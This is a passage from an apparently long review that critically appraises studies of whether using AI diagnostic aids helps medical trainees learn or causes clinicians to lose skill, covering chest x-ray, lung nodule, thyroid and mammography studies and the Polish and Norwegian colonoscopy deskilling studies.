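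The comparison group did not learn much either. Its members had read 350 x-rays unaided before the final stage, and their sensitivity was still only 46%. The sets may have differed in difficulty, but residents seem to learn little from reading a few hundred x-rays without teaching, with or without CAD. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large, quick benefit from CAD alone, but it is weak evidence about the effects of years of daily use.

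### Medical students and a program that was often wrong

In *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Chest X-Ray Disease Prediction System*, Dao, Harmouch and colleagues (2022) also tested their participants, 32 third-year medical students in Montreal, after taking the AI away. The AI was Chester, a free program that rates 14 findings on a chest x-ray and shows which pixels influenced each rating.

The students took two exams of 15 x-rays each. In the first, a randomly chosen half could use Chester. Everyone could search the internet, and everyone received the correct answers with explanations afterwards. In the second exam, nobody had help.

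| Group | First exam | Second exam, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Chester allowed in the first exam | 72.1% | 76.7% |
| No Chester | 69.2% | 78.3% |

The second exam did measure independent skill, and the groups' scores did not differ significantly. The gap was 1.6 points, or about a quarter of one x-ray per student. But with so few students and x-rays, the data can't rule out that Chester raised the second score by about 8 points or lowered it by about 11.

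Dao and colleagues ask whether Chester hindered its users' learning, because only the other group improved significantly between the exams. But Chester's users had its help in the first exam and not in the second, so the change in their scores understates how much they learned. Also, a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other don't establish that the gains differ.

Even a good teaching tool might have failed this test. The fifteen x-rays included about one example of each finding, and Chester was right on only nine of the x-rays. Its users also received the same answer key as everyone else, so the experiment tested whether a rather inaccurate AI adds anything to correct answers, not whether it could teach someone who had no answers.

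The students rated their likelihood of using Chester again at 4.1 out of 5, although they had just seen how often it was wrong. Satisfaction surveys are common in research on AI in education, and this result is a good reason not to treat them as evidence of learning.

### Studies that measured only aided reading

Some studies describe radiologists' better performance with AI as a gain in skill. Savardi and colleagues had eight residents score lung damage from COVID-19 on x-rays, from 0 to 18, and called their improvement with AI "upskilling". The residents' errors shrank as they moved from no AI to AI on demand and then to AI built into the display. Their agreement with one another rose from 0.67 to 0.79 and then 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

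The residents also resisted the AI's worst mistakes to some extent. When the AI's score was off by more than 3 points, the residents' scores were off by an average of 2.9 points with AI on demand and 2.8 with AI built in. Savardi and colleagues treat this as resilience to deskilling, but it measures reliance, because the residents could see the AI's answer when they gave their scores.

Each resident read a different set of 50 x-rays in each condition, and nobody tested them without AI afterwards. The study therefore measured how well they read with AI, but not whether using it improved their own skill. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten residents flagged 72% of the breasts that two experts considered suspicious when they read mammograms without AI, and 82% when they reassessed them with it. That study didn't test the residents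 without AI afterwards either.

The COVID-19 study does suggest that residents were interested in learning. When the AI was optional, they asked for it in 70% of cases, and they said this was mainly to get feedback on their own judgement. Most would also prefer to see the AI's output after forming an opinion.

### Beginners who did learn

*Artificial intelligence-based education assists medical students' interpretation of hip fracture* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reported a clear improvement in unaided reading. Thirty Taiwanese medical students looked for hip fractures on 100 x-rays. Half then read 100 more with heat maps from a program called HipGuide. Finally, everyone read another 100 unaided.

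The HipGuide users' accuracy rose from 75.7% before using the program to 88.9% with it, and was still 84.9% a week later without it. The other students' accuracy rose from 75.9% to 78.7%. The HipGuide users' accuracy without the program improved by 6.4 points more than the other students' (p = 0.042).

The main weakness, as Dao and colleagues point out, is that the HipGuide group practised on 100 extra x-rays. Those students might have improved just as much by reading the same x-rays unaided. The French residents' results suggest that practice without answers does little, but this may not hold for beginners. A fair test would have given the other students the same 100 images without heat maps.

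The review *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* suggests two reasons why users seemed to learn from HipGuide but not from Chester. HipGuide's users only had to decide whether the hip was broken, while Chester's had to consider many possible findings. HipGuide's users also trained on 100 images, compared with 15 for Chester's. HipGuide was more accurate too, at 91% in its developers' own test.

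In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), He, Li and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal practice and recruited far more people. In two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital, 576 medical trainees with no experience of radiological diagnosis learned to tell cancerous from benign lung nodules on CT scans. Everyone attended a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, then judged 30 scans, half of which showed cancer.

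For some trainees, the workshop cases came with AI output that outlined the nodule, gave the probability of cancer and listed measurements such as density, volume and dimensions. The other trainees covered the same cases with the same instructor, but without it. The first experiment had four groups of 84 people, who had AI only in the workshop, only during the 30 scans, in both or in neither.

| AI in the workshop | AI during the 30 scans | Accuracy |
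|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% |

The first two rows show the effect on independent skill. Trainees who had AI only in the workshop later scored 3.2 points higher when reading without it (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.3), or about one more correct scan in 30. Having AI on the screen during the 30 scans helped more than twice as much, but that gain doesn't show that trainees read better on their own.

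The workshop with AI mainly reduced false alarms. The published figures imply that unaided specificity rose from about 57% to 67%, while sensitivity fell from about 79% to 75%, a drop that could be due to chance. Greater reluctance to call a nodule cancerous does not fully explain the trainees' improvement, since a rough calculation from the group averages suggests that it would have added only about one point of accuracy on its own.

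The second experiment is more like the French one. One group judged the first 15 scans with AI and the last 15 without it, while another judged all 30 without AI. On the last 15, the trainees who had just used AI were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the others, a difference of about one and a half scans.

### Why did these trainees learn when the French residents did not?

The results may conflict less than they seem to. The French experiment had four people in each group and could not rule out a benefit of several points. The Chinese experiments had about 80 per group, so they deserve much more weight on whether AI can teach at all.

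The learners also differed in experience. Someone who has had one lecture on lung nodules doesn't know which features matter, and can learn a good deal in 15 cases from an outline with a few measurements. Residents already know the obvious features, and the abnormalities they still miss are presumably harder to learn.

The AI was also much more accurate than the Chinese trainees. It classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly (83%), while unaided trainees averaged 68%. The trainees could learn from its answers without anyone confirming each one, because the AI was usually right when the trainees were wrong. A more skilled reader would get less reliable lessons from the same AI.

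Finally, the Chinese trainees only had to decide whether a nodule was cancerous, while the French residents had to search the whole x-ray for five abnormalities. Recognising a cancer is a smaller task than finding it, and trainees may learn to recognise cancers from the AI's output without learning to find them.

The Chinese experiments also have limits. The unaided scans came straight after the AI-assisted ones, so the trainees may have forgotten what they learned soon afterwards. The workshop result may reflect better teaching materials more than anything specific to AI, since an instructor could also draw an outline and list the measurements.

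The AI workshop did not clearly teach trainees when to distrust the AI, either. The AI was wrong on five of the 30 scans. Trainees who had AI only for the 30 scans overruled its wrong answers 67% of the time, compared with 66% for those who had also had it in the workshop. He et al. report an improvement only when they use a stricter cut-off, which counts the AI as calling a nodule benign unless it gives at least a 95% chance of cancer. A doctor would hardly read a 90% chance of cancer as reassuring, so this is weak evidence that the trainees had learned when to overrule the AI.

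People who learn from the same program may also come to make the same mistakes, which matters when two radiologists check each other's work. He and colleagues calculated how often groups of three trainees, working without AI, would be right if they decided by majority vote. Groups that had used AI in the workshop would be right 73.3% of the time, 6.4 points below what they would achieve if their errors were unrelated. For groups that had not used it, the shortfall was 5.1 points. The difference is small, and the AI-trained groups were still more accurate overall.

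### What is missing when a reader sees only the AI's output?

He and colleagues describe learning from experience as a cycle in which the learner looks for relevant features, makes a judgement, finds out whether it was right and adjusts. AI output can remove or weaken several of these steps.

When a radiologist and the AI disagree, the radiologist can't tell from the AI's output alone who was right. Suppose a resident calls an x-ray normal and the AI marks a nodule. The resident should learn to look harder at such spots if the nodule is real, but to ignore them if it is a blood vessel seen end-on. Without a CT scan or a senior colleague's opinion, both cases look the same, and a resident who always believes the AI will learn some of its mistakes (mis-skilling).

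How often this would happen depends on the program and the reader. In the LungIMPACT trial, experts confirmed only a third of the AI's findings on x-rays where its reading differed from that of qualified staff. Beginners make more mistakes, so the AI would be right in a larger share of the cases where its reading differed from theirs, which would make it a better guide for them than for experts.

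Residents usually get some correction at work because a senior doctor checks their reports, as at the two Beijing hospitals that introduced AI for lung nodules. But if the AI points out a nodule the resident would have missed, and the resident adds it to the report, the senior sees only the corrected version. The senior then doesn't know that the resident needs help with nodules, and the resident never hears that they would have missed one.

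A mark also shows where to look, but not why this shadow is a tumour and a similar one is a rib crossing a vessel. Heat maps only partly solve this problem. Dao and colleagues explain that Chester's map for a lung abnormality might highlight pixels in the spine, perhaps because the program uses the spine to work out where the lungs are. A student who took the map as an explanation would look for lung disease in the wrong place.

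Effort also matters, because people remember more when they work something out, and AI output can let them skip that work. He et al. cite an experiment in which students practised mathematics with a version of GPT that gave complete solutions, then did worse when they lost access to it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked an AI for help in the middle stage later solved 3.42 puzzles per minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, which could account for some of the gap.

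The small number of corrections and the lack of explanations seem to explain the French residents' failure to improve better than lack of effort does. CAD was only their second reader, so they could not simply copy its marks, though they might have looked less carefully because they knew help was coming.

### Learning from 3,000 labelled images

If people fail to learn because they lack confirmed answers, they should learn from images that come with them, even without AI. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, with 26 doctors who had less than a year's experience of thyroid ultrasound. Eighteen were radiology residents, and the others came from fields such as surgery and family medicine.

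The doctors first judged 120 nodules as benign or malignant. They then studied 3,000 ultrasound images online, each with the correct label, spending an average of about four seconds on each. Immediately afterwards, they judged the same 120 nodules again, still unaided.

| Readers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 68.0% | 71.2% | 0.037 |
| Radiology residents | 69.9% | 74.2% | 0.013 |
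| Other doctors | 63.9% | 64.4% | 0.86 |

The AUC for all 26 readers rose from 0.679 to 0.713. It rose again to 0.758 when they took the test a third time, but they used AI on that test, so the second increase does not show that their own skill improved.

The result is consistent with doctors learning from confirmed answers, but the study can't establish that they do. It had no control group, and the doctors saw the same 120 nodules twice, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the test. Familiarity would presumably have helped the other doctors too, and they did not improve, but there were only eight of them, so this is weak evidence against that explanation.

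The labels were also the only feedback. Radiology residents may have been able to work out for themselves why a nodule was malignant, because they already knew what to look for on an ultrasound. The researchers suggest that the other doctors needed explanations with the labels.

The French residents read 200 x-rays with CAD, and the marks on them were unconfirmed. If it takes 3,000 labelled images to improve by a few points, the residents were unlikely to improve measurably.

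### Building AI into teaching

A teacher can supply the answers and reasons that the software does not. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, review several attempts to combine teaching with AI. In one trial, Lyu and colleagues divided 12 residents learning breast ultrasound into three groups. After training, the group that studied alone scored 38 out of 100, the group that studied with CAD scored 52, and the group taught in person by an expert scored 54. In a multicentre trial by Chen and colleagues, residents spent 18 months learning to diagnose thyroid nodules. Both AI-assisted training and specialist training without AI improved their accuracy more than conventional training did.

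Both results are promising, but the review does not specify whether the residents had the AI during the tests. If they did, the scores measure how well they read with its help. The review also describes RADHawk, a program that recommends relevant knowledge to trainees in children's radiology. It shortened reporting by 162 seconds per case and raised accuracy scores by 14% in relative terms. These gains appear to come from having the program at hand, so they don't show that the trainees' unaided work improved.

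*Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* (Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a one-hour lesson on grading tooth decay on x-rays. Both used the same teacher and 20 images, but one also showed students the AI's coloured outlines of suspected decay. A day later, 79 students graded 60 tooth surfaces on new x-rays without AI. Those who had seen the outlines graded 27.7 correctly on average, and the others 27.4.

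Neither group improved on its pre-lesson score (30.0 and 28.8). The lesson seems to have taught little that the test could detect, so the comparison is a poor way to judge whether AI outlines improve good teaching.

The lesson with AI does not seem to have made students any faster than the ordinary one. The AI group's average time fell from 17.2 minutes before the lesson to 12.8 on the final test, and the other group's fell from 19.8 to 15.8, so both sped up by about four minutes. Alkattan and colleagues see a benefit in speed because the AI group finished the final test sooner, but that group had also been faster before the lesson.

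AI can also create teaching images. Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, altered real x-rays to show how the same patient's lungs might have looked with a different condition. A student could compare a patient's healthy lungs with the same lungs with pneumonia, without being distracted by different ribs, hearts and body shapes. Because the disease should be the main difference, the comparison could show why an x-ray suggests pneumonia, which a mark on the image doesn't explain.

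The 42 students and doctors in the study scored 67% at choosing the correct altered image, on a scale that gave partial credit. But their only test of ordinary diagnosis came before this exercise, so the study can't show whether they learned from it. They were also less accurate on AI-generated x-rays than on real ones. If the software draws a disease slightly wrong, students might learn to recognise the software's version instead of the real one.

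*Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource* (Fu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the most informative of the three, is a randomized trial of 52 ultrasound residents learning TI-RADS, a scoring system for thyroid nodules that resembles BI-RADS. The AI judged each view of a nodule separately, so it sometimes gave the same nodule different scores from different angles. The trial used these inconsistencies to start discussions.

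In a 90-minute session, a teacher showed half of the residents these scores and asked them to:

1. compare the views
2. suggest why the AI's scores differed, such as a blurred edge or a poor angle
3. choose the view that best represented the nodule
4. justify a final category from all the evidence.

The other residents discussed the same 20 cases with the same teacher for the same length of time, but without the AI's scores or these prompts. Everyone took tests of 20 new nodules, and only the answers they gave before seeing any AI output counted.

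| Teaching | Correct before | Correct straight after | Correct four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI disagreements | 11.6 | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| Conventional | 11.5 | 12.5 | 11.7 |

Immediately after the session, the residents who had discussed the AI's disagreements classified 1.7 more nodules correctly without AI help than the others did (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 2.5), a sizeable gain from an hour and a half of teaching. But two experts had decided which categories were correct, so the residents got better at scoring nodules as experts do, not necessarily at detecting cancer.

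The gain may also have little to do with AI. Only the AI group was prompted to compare views and defend their choice, which a teacher could ask residents to do without any software. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and credit the course as a whole. A third group with the prompts but no AI would have separated the effect of the prompts from that of the AI.

Four weeks later, the difference had shrunk to 0.7 nodules and was no longer statistically significant (−0.1 to 1.6). The residents taught with AI disagreements had lost about two-thirds of their gain. He et al. tested their trainees immediately after the AI-assisted scans, so much of the ten-point advantage they found may also have faded within a month.

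## Do doctors get worse at reading without AI after using it?

Newly learned skills can fade within weeks, as they did for the residents in Fu and colleagues' trial. Doctors may also lose skills they have had for years if software takes over part of their work. Nobody knows how much this happens in radiology, because no published study seems to have tested practising radiologists without AI both before and after their department adopted it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, and it is mixed.

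### Telling skill loss from automation bias

AI could damage independent skill in three ways. Automation bias is a separate problem, because it happens while the AI is on.

| Problem | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | A doctor loses a skill they once had | The doctor's unaided reading gets worse after a period with AI, while that of similar doctors without AI does not |
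| Never-skilling | A trainee fails to acquire a skill because AI did the work | Trainees who learned with AI end up worse at unaided reading than trainees who learned without it |
| Mis-skilling | A doctor learns the AI's mistakes | Without AI, the doctor makes that program's typical mistakes more often than doctors who never used it |
| Automation bias | A doctor follows wrong AI output, or a missing mark | The doctor gets a case wrong with the AI on that they would have got right with it off |

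*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the most visible of the three skill problems because a doctor does worse on a test they used to pass. This decline is visible only if doctors keep taking tests without AI. Never-skilling is harder to notice because no score ever falls. Mis-skilling can leave the total score unchanged, for example if a radiologist gets better at spotting nodules in most of the lung but stops checking behind the heart, where the software rarely marks anything.

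Researchers sometimes count automation bias as skill loss. Savardi and colleagues, for example, treated residents' resistance to the AI's errors as resilience to deskilling. In the eye-tracking study, NHS readers using the AI found fewer of the cancers it missed than they did without it. Their performance may have returned to normal as soon as the AI was turned off, but nobody tested them again.

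The two problems may still be connected. *AI as Teammate* argues that doctors lose a little practice each time they leave a decision to the AI, and that these losses add up. This is plausible, but only testing doctors later without AI can show whether it happens.

### What direct evidence does radiology have?

Sánchez searched four databases up to 20 August 2026, covering all of medicine, and found only one study of doctors' unaided performance after exposure to AI, which was on colonoscopy. The search missed other relevant studies, including two more on colonoscopy and the French experiment, which found no lasting effect of CAD on how eight residents read chest x-rays. None of these studies tested practising radiologists.

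In *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026) call it an open question whether any of the three skill problems applies to radiology training. Two of the three authors are radiologists, and Beger works for GE HealthCare, which makes imaging equipment.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports skill loss in a neighbouring specialty, radiation oncology, where staff had used AI to plan cancer treatment. At a workshop, the researchers asked "a couple of dosimetrists" (staff who work out radiation doses) to make a plan from scratch without AI, and took the result as a sign of deskilling. But the exercise was informal, involved very few people, and had no earlier test for comparison. Planning a treatment is also a different skill from finding a tumour.

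### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers, so hospitals use the rate as a measure of skill.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed over 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the live video. The software then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

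The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with those from the three months afterwards, on days when the doctors worked without it. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the launch, when the doctors were still getting used to the software.

| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
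| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The detection rate in examinations without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age, sex and reason for the examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Less motivation and focus would still mean a loss of independent skill, but that loss might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

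### Was it a randomized trial?

The study's six-point fall comes from comparing colonoscopies before and after AI was introduced, and nobody randomly assigned patients or doctors to those periods. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on the risks of AI, wrongly describes the study as randomly assigning colonoscopies to compare their quality before and after exposure to AI. The mistake is understandable because the data came from centres in a randomized trial called ACCEPT, but that trial determined which days had AI once the software was in place.

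In the randomized part of the data, the difference between AI-on and AI-off days was about three points (rough 95% confidence interval −1.5 to 7.5). This estimates how much the AI helped while it was on, but doesn't show whether using it had made the doctors worse at reading without it.

### What else could explain the fall?

Patients in the later period were younger (a median of 59, against 62) and more of them were men (45%, against 38%). Younger people have fewer adenomas and men have more, so these differences have opposite effects, and adjusting for them barely changed the result. But the adjustment used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

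Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the later period. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. If these patients were less likely to have adenomas than the usual ones, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed.

Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested to the Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that workload might be responsible, since the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. But those figures count only diagnostic colonoscopies, and many of the extra ones presumably filled slots that screening had left empty, so the doctors may not have been much busier. The study has no record of how long they spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether they were rushing.

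The study also had no comparison group of centres without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that a before-and-after comparison like this one can't separate the effect of AI exposure from the effects of anything else that changed over the same months.

The detection rate with AI was also surprisingly low. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the rate by about 8 percentage points. If neither the doctors nor the patients had changed, we would expect a rate of around 36% with AI, but it was 25.3%. Either a group of patients with fewer adenomas or a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for would explain low rates both with and without AI.

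The fall also varied widely between centres. The centre that started highest, at 39.7%, dropped by 12 percentage points, while the one that started lowest, at 21.7%, dropped by about one. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean may have contributed. It could explain why some centres fell further than others, but it could explain the fall in the average only if the doctors had been lucky overall in the earlier period. The rate for the five women among the 19 endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance.

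*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes another objection, that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. This objection is weak because adenomas per colonoscopy did fall by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas stayed level, but there were so few that the data are consistent with a drop of nearly half. Advanced adenomas also tend to be larger, and doctors paying less attention would probably miss small ones first.

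The fall is probably real, but the study can't show how much of it, if any, is due to AI. In their reply to published letters, Budzyń and colleagues call their work "hypothesis-generating". *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) overstates the evidence by presenting the study as showing how quickly AI can erode people's abilities.

### A Norwegian study that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, and an adenoma is one kind. The odds ratios compare detection after the doctors stopped using AI with detection before they started.

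| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Afterwards, without AI | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The inexperienced group seems to have kept some of its gain, but this is mostly because the doctors with low detection rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase. The odds ratio, which adjusts for differences between doctors, is close to 1. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill.

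This contradicts the Polish result less than it seems to, because the confidence intervals overlap. The interval is 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced endoscopists and 0.53 to 0.89 for the Polish result, so both are consistent with a fall of between 11% and 24% in the odds.

The experienced Norwegians may also have had little reason to rely on the AI, since it hadn't helped them. Doctors who ignore a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it. The study also counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, so it could have missed a decline in finding the smallest ones, which are among those that AI helps most with.

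Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any harm might therefore fade once doctors go back to working without AI, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

The lack of change among the inexperienced doctors may not be reassuring. On average, about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and doctors at that stage might be expected to improve. If they would have improved without AI, their lack of progress is never-skilling. The study can't show whether they would have, because it had no group of trainees who worked without AI throughout.

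Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced, and rose among doctors who were already good at finding adenomas. Ordinary learning over the three years could have hidden a loss of skill there too. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that more research is needed to confirm the effect.

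### Do the colonoscopy results apply to x-rays and mammograms?

An endoscopist has to bring the bowel wall into view, including the parts behind folds. A doctor who hurries may never get an adenoma on camera, and nobody can go back and look again. With a mammogram, every reader sees the same image, and a second radiologist can read it the next day. So if the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas partly because they became less careful with the camera, that part of the decline has no counterpart in radiology.

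Budzyń and colleagues mention an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, and Gommers and colleagues found that radiologists using AI looked at less of the breast. In both fields, this narrower search might become a habit that persists without AI. But both experiments observed it while the AI was on, so they are evidence about reliance rather than lasting skill.

The Polish endoscopists still worked without AI on some days. A radiologist whose software marks every image gets no practice reading without it, and so could lose more skill.

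Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI when the same doctors work both with and without it. If using AI makes doctors worse without it, the control group will do worse than usual. This could also apply to MASAI, a radiology trial in which the same radiologists read for both groups. There is no evidence that their unaided reading had declined, but comparing the control group's results with the programme's results from before the trial would be a useful check.

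### Why can't screening programmes just look at their results?

The Polish study needed only 1,443 colonoscopies because doctors find adenomas in about a quarter of patients. Breast cancer is much rarer. Suppose a programme wants to know whether unaided sensitivity has fallen from 74%, roughly the figure for MASAI's control group, to 68%. That is a six-point drop, as in Poland. The number of women with cancer it needs in each period is about:

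(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.74 × 0.26 + 0.68 × 0.32) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 890

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to the usual 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning it would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. The middle bracket reflects how much the two percentages vary by chance.

In MASAI's control group, about 6.8 women per 1,000 had cancer, including those diagnosed between screens. At that rate, 890 cancers in each period correspond to about 130,000 women per period, or 260,000 in total, compared with 106,000 in all of MASAI.

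| Sensitivity falls from 74% to | Cancers needed per period | Women needed per period |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 130 | 20,000 |
| 68% | 890 | 130,000 |
| 71% | 3,500 | 510,000 |

The first row shows a relative drop of about a fifth, which matches the Polish result. A large programme could detect a drop that large, but not the smaller declines that seem more likely.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because the formula treats every cancer as an independent test. In practice, a few radiologists would read most of the images, and one unusual reader could shift the result. The programme would also have to wait about two years for the interval cancers to appear. It could avoid the wait by using the cancer detection rate instead, but a six-point loss of sensitivity would lower that rate only from 5.0 to 4.6 per 1,000, and detecting such a small change would take well over 400,000 women per period.

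Measuring unaided reading after adoption would also be hard to justify ethically if the AI finds more cancers, because the programme would have to switch the AI off for 130,000 women.

### Testing readers on the same difficult cases

Researchers could answer the question with far fewer readings by using a test that Britain already has. Everyone who reads mammograms for the NHS screening programme must take part in Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening (PERFORMS). Twice a year, they receive a set of 60 difficult cases with known outcomes, mark anything suspicious and rate how worrying it is. Taib and colleagues used ten of these sets to compare readers with an AI program from Lunit. The sets included 318 breasts with cancer, or about 32 per set. In MASAI's control group, a reader would have to read mammograms from about 4,700 women to see 32 cancers.

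A single reader's score is still too noisy to show much. With 32 cancers in each set and average sensitivity of 87.5%, chance alone would typically move the score by about 8 points from one set to the next. A group's average varies much less. Suppose researchers compare readers at centres that have adopted AI with readers at centres that have not, and individual changes between sets have a standard deviation of 10 points. They would need about 45 readers in each group to detect a six-point difference between the groups, and about 175 in each to detect a three-point difference.

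That is feasible, because the ten sets averaged about 700 readers each, and years of past scores could provide the baseline. Trainees take the test too (Taib and colleagues excluded 117 from their analysis), so researchers might also be able to detect never-skilling in the same data. To detect mis-skilling, they could run the AI on the cases and check whether its users had begun to miss the same cancers it does.

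Some evidence suggests that PERFORMS can detect changes in how people read. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, describe a special 2021 test set that aimed to reduce needless recalls. The 317 readers who took the ordinary tests before and after it had a significantly lower recall rate afterwards. But there was no comparison group, so the rate may have fallen because the later ordinary test contained fewer misleading cases.

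Chen and colleagues also report that PERFORMS scores reflect performance in real screening. The scores can't reflect it perfectly, because of the prevalence effect and because readers know they are being tested.

This weakness matters most if Budzyń and colleagues are right about the cause. A radiologist who has become less attentive in daily work may still concentrate hard for 60 test cases and score as well as ever. PERFORMS would detect a loss of ability much better than a loss of effort, so a good score would not prove that radiologists still read as well without AI in the clinic.

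The choice of centres could also bias the comparison. Centres that adopt AI early may be short of staff or unusually keen on research, and their readers' scores might have diverged from those at other centres even without AI. To check for that, researchers would need several sets of scores from before the centres adopted AI. They would also need to make sure the AI was off during the test, since readers view the cases on their usual hospital systems.

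### Does losing the skill matter if the AI is always there?

In a US survey that Lenharo cites, 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. But people regularly give up skills to machines, often with good reason.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue that apparent deskilling may be "skill reallocation". If AI reliably spots polyps, an endoscopist can spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each polyp. They compare AI with calculators and autopilot. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills.

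A simple calculation also supports accepting some loss of skill. Suppose AI raises a programme's sensitivity from 74% to 80%, but after years of use the radiologists' sensitivity without it is only 68%. If the AI fails for 1% of examinations, overall sensitivity is still 79.9%. It would fall back to 74% only if the AI were off for half of examinations. Rare breakdowns are therefore a weak argument against AI, although a long breakdown would concentrate the harm on the women screened during it.

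A better argument is that radiologists need the same skill while the AI is on. Users of a calculator don't need to check its sums because it is almost never wrong, but the Lunit program that Taib and colleagues tested missed 11% of cancers at its recommended threshold. In a programme where radiologists use AI as an aid, only they can catch such misses. If they get worse at finding cancers alone, they will probably get worse at this too, and the 80% in the example will not stay at 80%. Even with the AI on, the Polish doctors' detection rate was lower than before AI arrived, though chance or different patients could explain the difference.

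Supervision matters most when the software changes. In Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers used to a good AI may overlook a change in its performance after an update. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025) argued that lost skill could matter even if doctors find more cancer, because an unsupervised AI with a bias could repeat the same mistake on a massive scale.

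Van de Sande and colleagues accept much of this. They consider reallocation unsafe if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is unavailable, working badly or misleading them, and they want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. The disagreement is about which skills are worth keeping. It probably matters little if radiologists get slower at measuring nodules by hand, but they need to remain able to find cancers that the software misses, at least for as long as they are responsible for checking it.

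Patients may not accept the loss of skill either. In *Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms*, the women supported AI in breast screening only if certain conditions were met, including that human readers stay in control and maintain their skills.

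## Which displays, reading rules and training protect a radiologist's judgement?

Human readers can stay in control of screening only if they notice when the AI is wrong. To help them, researchers have proposed explanations of the AI's output, different displays, rules about when to look at the output, training, and regular checks on how doctors use the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest letting the AI decide some cases and radiologists the others, which would avoid part of the problem. The safeguards below are for cases that both help decide, and few studies have tested these safeguards with both correct and incorrect AI output.

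### Boxes on the image or similar past cases

An explanation should let the radiologist check the AI's answer. If a program reports pneumonia and draws a box around the part of the lung that led to the diagnosis, the radiologist can look there and decide whether to agree. Another kind of explanation shows a typical pneumonia x-ray from the program's training images, so the radiologist can judge whether the patient's x-ray resembles it.

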